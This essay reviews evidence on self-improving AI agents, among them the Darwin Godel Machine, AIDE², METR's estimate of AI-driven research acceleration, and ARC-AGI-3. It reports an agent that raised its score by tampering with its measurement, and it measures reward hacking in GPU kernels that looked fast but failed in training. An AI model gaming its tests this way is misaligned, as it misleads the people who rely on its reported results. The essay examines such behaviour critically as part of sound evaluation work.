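The best-known self-improving coding agent takes its name from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on tests. It keeps an archive that begins with a single agent. In each round, a program chooses some agents from the archive, and each edits a copy of its own code. The program tests the new versions on coding tasks, adds those that still work to the archive, and discards the rest.

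The archive keeps versions that are not currently the best, because a later improvement may build on one of them. Ren and colleagues describe the result as an expanding tree of agents that explores several paths in parallel. The agents can edit their own code, but not the program that maintains the archive and chooses the parents.

The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The underlying model stayed fixed during each run, so the gains did not come from a better model.

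The study included two useful controls. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements to the agent could not help it make further improvements. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest version. The full system did better than both, which is good evidence that self-modification and the archive each contributed to the gain. Most later studies lack comparisons this direct.

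Noise is unlikely to explain a rise of 30 points. Even with a standard error of 5 points, picking the top scorer from 100 equally capable agents would add only about 12.5 points. But the researchers chose which agents to build on using the same two benchmarks they reported results on, so the final scores are probably somewhat too high, and part of the gain may be specific to those benchmarks. They also reported that an agent had raised a score by tampering with how it was measured.

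Neither benchmark is strong evidence of general coding ability today. Their problems and many solutions are public, so newer models may have trained on them. SWE-bench's tests are also too lenient. Researchers still use SWE-bench, but several of the 2026 studies rely more on Terminal-Bench, which is harder to saturate, though also public.

### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a better way to separate the scores an agent saw from those that determined whether it was kept. The system, AIDE², has two loops.

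In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a way to measure how well it works. It edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one solution. The tasks include training machine-learning models, designing algorithms for optimisation puzzles and improving the harnesses of other agents. The research agent sees only a public score while it works, and its grade is based on a separate set of data that it never sees.

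In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier research agents' code and grades and rewrites the best one. The system runs the new version on all the tasks and keeps it only if its average grade on the hidden data is higher. The outer agent therefore sees the hidden grades, but the agent it rewrites does not. About a quarter of the graded versions that the system rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so selecting on that score could have sent the search in a different direction.

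Weco AI's starting agent was a simplified version of its earlier agent, AIDE. In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The starting agent always tried to improve its best solution so far, while the final agent divided its efforts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites. The final agent also read a short summary of its earlier work instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts.

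#### How much of the rise was luck?

Seven accepted improvements may sound like strong evidence, but luck alone would produce several. If all the versions were equally good, the second one graded would have a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third would have a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier versions, and so on. In a run of 100 versions, the expected number of new records after the first is

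1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The estimate of 4.2 chance records holds however large or small the grading noise is. Seven or more records would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites, no more than luck would produce. The estimate is probably too high, because some proposals crashed and received no grade, and others were clearly worse than their parent.

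The timing of the records is more encouraging. By luck alone, new records would become rarer as a run went on, with about 1.6 expected from step 20 onward. The main run had five, at steps 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The cut-off at step 20 is arbitrary, but this many late records suggests that at least some of the improvements were real.

The size of the rise is hard to judge without knowing the grading error. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 equally good agents would, on average, appear to gain 0.075, the same as in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, and acknowledge that a single lucky grade can misdirect the rest of the search.

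Part of the rise may also have come from a repair to the test. One task's scoring program crashed on every test case if any case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch fixed a real fault, but it could have raised the agent's score without making it a better researcher.

#### The outside benchmarks

The best evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the search and so provide the fresh test needed for the agent it selected. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research projects. In WeatherBench 2, the agent improves a weather-forecasting program, a kind of task that did not appear in the search.

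| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

*Average scores with one standard error; higher is better*

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three benchmarks and probably did on the fourth, which has only one task and three runs per agent. This is strong evidence that the search found improvements that carry over to new tasks.

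The evidence that it beat human engineering is weaker. The final agent and the human-built agent were practically equal on FML-Bench, and they differed by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. The final agent had a large lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there because it did no better than the simplified starting agent. Weco's product ranked above six other agents on FML-Bench, though by small margins, so its use as a baseline is better supported on that benchmark than on the others.

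Some of the gain over the starting agent is due to a flaw in that agent's design. It put its full history into every prompt, and five of its runs on FML-Bench ended early because the prompt had grown too long for the model. An engineer could have fixed this without an eight-day search. The human-built agent did not have this problem, so comparing against it is more informative.

A stronger model does not explain the gain, because Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer agent throughout and Gemini 3 Flash powered every research agent during the search. The researchers also tested the starting and final harnesses with two stronger models. The final harness did better with both on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench with Claude Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error. The claim is limited to the code around a model, since AIDE² did not improve the model itself.

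#### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned to exploit their scores. The agents had to speed up graphics-chip kernels and saw how fast each one ran on its own. The researchers then used the kernels to train real neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it appeared more than 2% faster on its own but crashed or kept less than half of its speedup in training.

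The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 combinations of kernel and network) for the starting agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one, compared with 39% (15 of 38) for the human-built agent. The improvement over the starting agent is encouraging, but the difference from the human-built agent is only three cases. The definition also includes kernels that the agent wrote in good faith but that did not work well in a larger program, so a lower rate may mean that the agent had become better at writing kernels rather than less inclined to cheat.

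All the authors work at Weco AI, which sells research agents and built both the starting agent and the human-built comparison. They have a commercial interest in the result, so an independent repeat would be valuable. They were open about the noise, though, and published the repeat runs, which look less impressive than the main one. They tested only agents from the main run on the outside benchmarks. That run had accepted the most rewrites, so it is unclear how good an agent a typical run would produce. A separate test of whether an improved agent was also better at making improvements was inconclusive.

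### Other comparisons with human-built agents

Other studies have found smaller gains, or gains that still fell short of human engineering. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve the same starting harness for up to 20 rounds. A separate, fixed model then used each finished harness on 448 tasks that had not guided the changes. The starting harness scored 29.7 and the best finished one 46.3. A combination of three human-built harnesses, one for each type of task, scored 47.5.

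| Type of task | Starting harness | Best evolved score | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

The largest gain came from filling an obvious gap. The starting harness could run commands but had no dedicated web search tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, built some. Gains were small on office work, which needed more specialised procedures. The evolved harnesses led on general tasks by two tasks out of 64, and Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

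The benchmark may also overstate the gains from self-improvement. Huang and colleagues selected tasks on which better harnesses had tended to score higher, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. They identified these tasks using harnesses evolved by four models, and three of those models then took the top three places. Those three may be the strongest models, but the selection could also have favoured their style of harness.

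In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness over four rounds on three tasks about making computer systems more efficient. They found that gains shrank as tasks became less like those three. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.12 on the original tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. Reporting only the first result would make the improvement look twice as large as it was on similar new tasks.

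The same study controls well for the effect of experience. Midway through a run, Li and colleagues had two agents continue from copies of the current solution, one with its memory intact and one without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. They compared the next version each produced. Memory raised the average score for six of the seven models, by 0.036 to 0.145, and lowered it slightly for the seventh. Since both agents had the same starting solution, the difference comes from memory rather than the solution's quality.

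Improving how models learn seems harder still. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. On a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0, the average score was 0.166 and the best system reached 0.250. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learned.

These results do not contradict AIDE², because the tasks, budgets and starting points differ. They suggest that large gains over a simple starting point are common, but clear leads over good human engineering are much less common.

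### Why equal attempts are not equal compute

A self-improving system makes many attempts at its tasks while it searches, so the fair comparison is with an unchanged agent that can also make many attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran this comparison on Terminal-Bench with three models. Every method could make five attempts per task and use the tests to see which succeeded.

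| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 67.6 |
| Five attempts with the original harness, keeping any that passed | 82.0 |
| One attempt with the evolved harness | 69.7 |
| Evolved harness, counting success in any of five attempts | 79.0 |

Repeated attempts with the original harness did better than evolution, even when the evolved agent was also scored on its best of five attempts. Most of the apparent benefit of evolution therefore came from trying several times. Wang and colleagues also found that the evolved harnesses carried over poorly to new tasks. This weakens a reasonable argument for evolving a harness, which is that developers can run the search once and reuse the result on new tasks, while repeated attempts require extra computation every time and a test to identify the successes.

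Long games were an exception. In these games, the agent has to adapt to unfamiliar rules and receives detailed feedback. With matched budgets, evolving a harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and by 11% on another set.

Matching budgets is difficult. *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that enters data-science competitions by running a succession of agents. Each agent starts a fresh conversation, runs about three experiments and usually inherits the files of an earlier agent. The system keeps three lines of solutions and continues for up to 20 rounds, so it has a nominal allowance of 3 × 20 × 3 = 180 attempts.

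For comparison, the researchers told a single agent to make 180 attempts in one long conversation. In 14 of 16 competitions, it stopped before using 90% of them, after a median of 22.5 experiments, often saying that further work seemed pointless. AgentGA beat 71.1% of human teams on average, compared with 61.2% for the single agent. Both were allowed the same amount of search, but they did not use equal compute. AgentGA ran 4.7 times as many experiments overall and spent 20.7 times as much on the language model.

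Tan and colleagues also ran the same system with every agent starting from scratch, which separates the benefit of starting again from the benefit of inheritance. With all 20 rounds, this control beat 67.3% of human teams, so about six of the ten points separating AgentGA from the single agent appeared without any inheritance. The control ran more experiments than AgentGA (4,007 against 3,286) but spent less on the language model (roughly $74 against $155), so even here, matching one measure of effort would leave the other unequal.

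Agents with the same budget can also use very different amounts of it. In *RSIGym* (2026), research agents spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of theirs. Equal budgets are fair for testing which agent does better when left alone, because using little of a budget can itself be a weakness. To test whether self-improvement beats simpler uses of the same resources, researchers need to match what each system actually spends. They can do this by restarting the simpler agent whenever it stops early and keeping its best solution, chosen on data separate from the final test.

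## What would show that improvement compounds?

Matched budgets and fresh tests can show that self-improvement made an agent better, but a fixed improver could have produced the whole gain. Improvement compounds only if the improver gets better too, so that earlier gains help produce later ones.

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds a gain g of 10 points to an agent's score. The gain might stay at 10 in every round. It might shrink by 10% each time because the easiest improvements come first, or grow by 10% because the improver is getting better. If r is the ratio of each gain to the one before, the total after n rounds is

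total gain = 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

or simply 10n when r = 1.

| Rounds | Shrinking gains (r = 0.9) | Constant gains (r = 1) | Growing gains (r = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 | 41 | 50 | 61 |
| 10 | 65 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 88 | 200 | 573 |

The shrinking series never reaches 100. But after three rounds, all three agents have improved steadily and their totals are within about 6 points of each other. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, nobody could tell the three series apart. In the growing series, the third gain is 2.1 points larger than the first, but the error in that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points because it combines the errors in four scores.

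More rounds make compounding easier to see, but growing gains can have other causes. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if AI had no part in inventing it.

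The choice of score can also make steady improvement look like compounding. If a single mistake ruins a 20-step job, steady gains in the success rate per step produce growing gains in the success rate for the whole job.

Gains can also shrink while the improver is getting better. If the improver becomes 10% more effective each round but the remaining improvements become 15% harder to find, each gain will be about 4% smaller than the last (1.10/1.15 ≈ 0.96). Compounding requires an improver that gets better, but that alone does not guarantee that progress speeds up.

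### Testing one improver against another

Researchers can directly test whether improvement compounds by giving the old improver and the new one copies of the same starting agent and equal budgets. They keep both improvers fixed during the test, then compare the best agent from each on held-out tasks. They also need to repeat the whole comparison, because a single search can find a good agent by luck.

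Comparing two improvers by their gains can mislead if they start from different agents. Suppose an old improver raises an agent from 40 points to 50, and a new one then raises it from 50 to 58. The new improver added fewer points, but it started with a stronger agent, which was harder to improve. If it can raise the original agent from 40 to 55 with the same resources the old one used, it is the better improver.

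*Hyperagents* includes a test of this kind for a system that can rewrite both its task-solving part and its improver. The underlying language model stays fixed, as do the rules for grading agents and choosing which ones to build on.

The researchers first ran a control in which the original improver made every change. The tasks included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, systems that could rewrite their improver had median test scores over five runs of 0.710 on the papers and 0.372 on the robot, compared with 0.0 and 0.213 over five runs for systems with the fixed improver.

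They then froze improvers developed on those two tasks and gave each 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The table shows how much the test score rose from the starting agent to the best new one.

| Carried over from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
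| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the improvers had learned something that was also useful in a new subject. They had added records of past scores and notes on which changes had worked, and both would help with almost any task.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero at grading mathematics because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the rise to 0.630 could come from fixing that one fault. The original improver usually failed to fix it within 50 rounds, which is a real weakness, but this is little evidence of how the two improvers would compare once the format was fixed. Starting both from an agent that already used the right format would test this.

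In a longer experiment, the improvers kept changing for 200 rounds. Systems that started with the experienced improvers reached a median of 0.640, and systems that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. If the gains had compounded strongly, the first group should have pulled further ahead, but the second had nearly caught up.

The researchers point out that progress gets harder at higher scores, which could have narrowed the gap. There was still some room for improvement, since a human-built grader scored 0.670 and a system that started from it reached 0.700. They conclude that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

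### AIDE²'s ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AIDE², the system in which an outer agent rewrites a research agent. They call it the "ignition test", because they expect self-improvement to accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at running the process than the agent that discovered it. They compared two outer agents, the best research agent from the first 50 steps of the main run and the human-built one used in that run. Both started by rewriting the same research agent, and each made three runs of 50 steps.

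The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent approached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

The design is sound, but it could have missed a real difference. Both sides finished close to the main run's best grade of 0.778, so there may have been little left to gain on these tasks, in which case two unequal improvers would look the same. The grades also came from the same tasks that guided the search.

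A conclusive test would take a lot of running time. If final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, researchers would need about 63 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01. At the main run's pace of 100 steps in eight days, that would take about 500 days of running time, though many runs could happen at once.

### Why more AI-written code is not a rate of progress

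AI companies make a broader claim about compounding, in which the whole company, including its researchers, computers and current models, does the improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work changed from people writing code on laptops to agents writing and editing entire files. Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

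These figures measure who does the work and how much code is produced, but research also involves choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project takes 60% + 5% = 65% of its former time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

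The share of code written by AI is even less informative. AI might write 90% of the code at two companies, but if engineers at one use the time they save to run more experiments and engineers at the other spend it all checking the AI's work, only the first company is moving faster.

The eightfold increase is still some evidence of faster research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used several economic models to estimate what the increase implies. By every estimate, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. These estimates are higher than the one in the example above because Anthropic measured the amount of code, not the speed of writing it. If research became 1.5 times as fast but was done in the same way, it would need only 1.5 times as much code, so eight times as much useful code suggests a larger change.

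Kwa's estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI-written code is twice as long for the same job, the real increase is fourfold. He notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Surveying employees does not settle whether improvement compounds either. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion on other grounds but considered the survey poor evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

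By October, employees using the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these polls little weight too, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

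### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

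The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 times did not include its newest internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the results from the public models alone. The internal models continued the faster trend, which makes that explanation much less likely.

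METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI, though with great uncertainty. For a doubled pace, this implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. AI was mostly assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

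The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. The 80% figure depends on judgement because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving others a "roadmap" for going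 faster.

There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful interpretation less likely.

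A doubled pace of research is consistent with compounding but does not establish it, because AI tools could have doubled the pace once and it might then stay there. Three more years at double speed would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead kept doubling each year, running at 2, 4 and then 8 times the old rate, those three years would bring 14 years' worth. One comparison between two periods cannot show which of these will happen.

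In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The extrapolation assumes that faster research will keep producing AI that speeds up research further, which one doubling cannot prove.

Compounding is still a serious possibility. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Repeating the assessment regularly, with the same index and less redaction, would show whether the pace of improvement is still rising.

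### Two research questions, two rejections

Most of the evidence so far concerns tasks with a clear score, but researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the original authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a top conference.

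The questions are open-ended, the agent cannot look up the answers, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. Ordinary peer review is a weaker test, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

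Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other on detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a prediction model has learned from. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate computing credits. The authors graded its papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept").

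The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged their computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. People intervened to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The graders found a few minor results interesting.

The main problem was judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small, weak experiments, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They could ask a copy of the model to review their drafts. It rejected every one, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether the AI reviewer could recognise good work, because both papers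 were bad.

Failures need the same caution as successes. At the 95% confidence level used earlier for runs of successes, two rejections in two attempts rule out only success rates above 78%. The low grades are more informative than narrow rejections would have been, and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness produced similar failures. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also too few to support the general claim in the title of the researchers' AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

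Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, are stronger than the models in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models and better harnesses.

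The rejections do not contradict METR's estimate, because an agent can speed up research by doing the engineering while people choose the direction. Agents' poor judgement would limit the speedup if people still had to make most of the important decisions. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well.

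## What would a test have to show to support a claim of progress toward general intelligence?

Improvement could compound for years within a narrow range of tasks, as it would if a chess program learned faster every month but still played only chess. Claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore need separate evidence of breadth. Researchers disagree about what that evidence should be, partly because they define general intelligence differently.

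### Definitions of general intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, high skill alone proves little, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A measure of intelligence has to account for what the system already knew, how much practice it needed and how unfamiliar the new tasks were. An agent that learns many unfamiliar tasks from little practice would be good evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

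*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates systems by what they can do, regardless of how they learned it. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. To count as general, a system must perform at these levels across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Good evidence would be a comparison of its scores with those of skilled people on many realistic tasks.

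*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) assesses whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% overall. Good evidence would be a score profile without serious gaps.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test for "supraintelligence", or intelligence beyond the human range. The test uses a formal measure of complexity to grade the difficulty of its problems. A high score could show exceptional ability at such problems, but the test would not cover most human abilities.

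An agent might beat 90% of skilled adults at 80 out of 100 kinds of desk work, yet forget everything when a session ends and need 1,000 practice games to learn a game that people learn in ten.

| Definition | Verdict on the agent | Effect of adding a lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Far from general, because it needs 100 times as much practice as people | None, unless it then learns from fewer games |
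| Morris and colleagues | Expert at most tasks, but its slow learning could disqualify it as general | Little |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 85%, if it earns full marks for eight abilities, half marks for reasoning and none for memory storage | Up to 10 points more |

The agent's developers could truthfully report ten points of progress under one definition and none under another.

### From a score to a claim of generality

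Whichever definition they choose, people who infer general ability from a test score rely on four premises:

1. The tasks represent a broad range.
2. Nobody optimised the system for them.
3. The score measures the ability in question.
4. The comparison with people is fair.

If any of these is false, a system without general ability may also do well, which makes a good score weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is general, and that a general system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a narrow system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is general to

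(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

If developers can train a narrow system to pass 60% of the time, the same result raises it only to 28%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of this argument because its designers built it around Chollet's definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

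The benchmark consists of 135 puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player receives no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. To limit the value of outside knowledge, the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

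The designers used automated play to check that random moves would almost never complete a level, except for the easy opening levels. They also checked whether the games differed enough from one another. If a single program that solved two games was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules.

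The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)².

The human figure is roughly the median for first-time players who finished the level. An agent scores 69% if it needs 1.2 times as many actions, 25% if it needs twice as many, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

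Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. An agent that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. This scoring suits Chollet's definition, which values quick learning, but it means a low score doesn't necessarily show that an agent failed to solve the game.

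### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, the four leading models the foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four models | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
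| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra scores are ARC Prize's verified results, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Another post on the same blog, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), gives the 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not give the setup. The entries there for OpenAI's newest models match those models' adapted scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapted score too.

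The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can keep the notes it writes in its replies but loses its private reasoning after each move. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off.

Mixing the two columns exaggerates the progress between models. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a very large gain for two months. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would put the gain at 92 points.

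### Does an adapted harness measure the model or the whole system?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9% but did not give the lower score beside that figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the company had declared the AGI era based on the adapted result.

OpenAI had already argued for the adapted setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its own products keep that reasoning. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model.

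The results for GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI on this point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The model could evidently work out nearly all the games when it kept its memory, even at the lowest reasoning setting. People who took the test also kept their memories, so the adapted setup is closer to the human conditions in this respect.

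A harness can also contain human solutions. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness after studying three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that purpose-built harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. General memory settings that a company uses for all its customers don't have this problem.

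The adapted score therefore measures a whole system, and it is fair evidence about that system if the same settings apply to every task. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but it partly measures how well a model performs after losing its reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

### Are the games varied enough?

All 135 games use the same grid and the same few controls, and their rules and goals are fixed. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Stooke and colleagues' claim about XLand had the same weakness, although the ARC games' rules vary more than those of XLand's games.

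A narrow test can arguably support a broad claim if it isolates an ability that many other tasks require, such as discovering unknown rules. This inference often works for people. An essay from the University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam, which predicts competence because the understanding needed to pass also helps with legal work. The essay argues that the same inference doesn't hold for AI systems.

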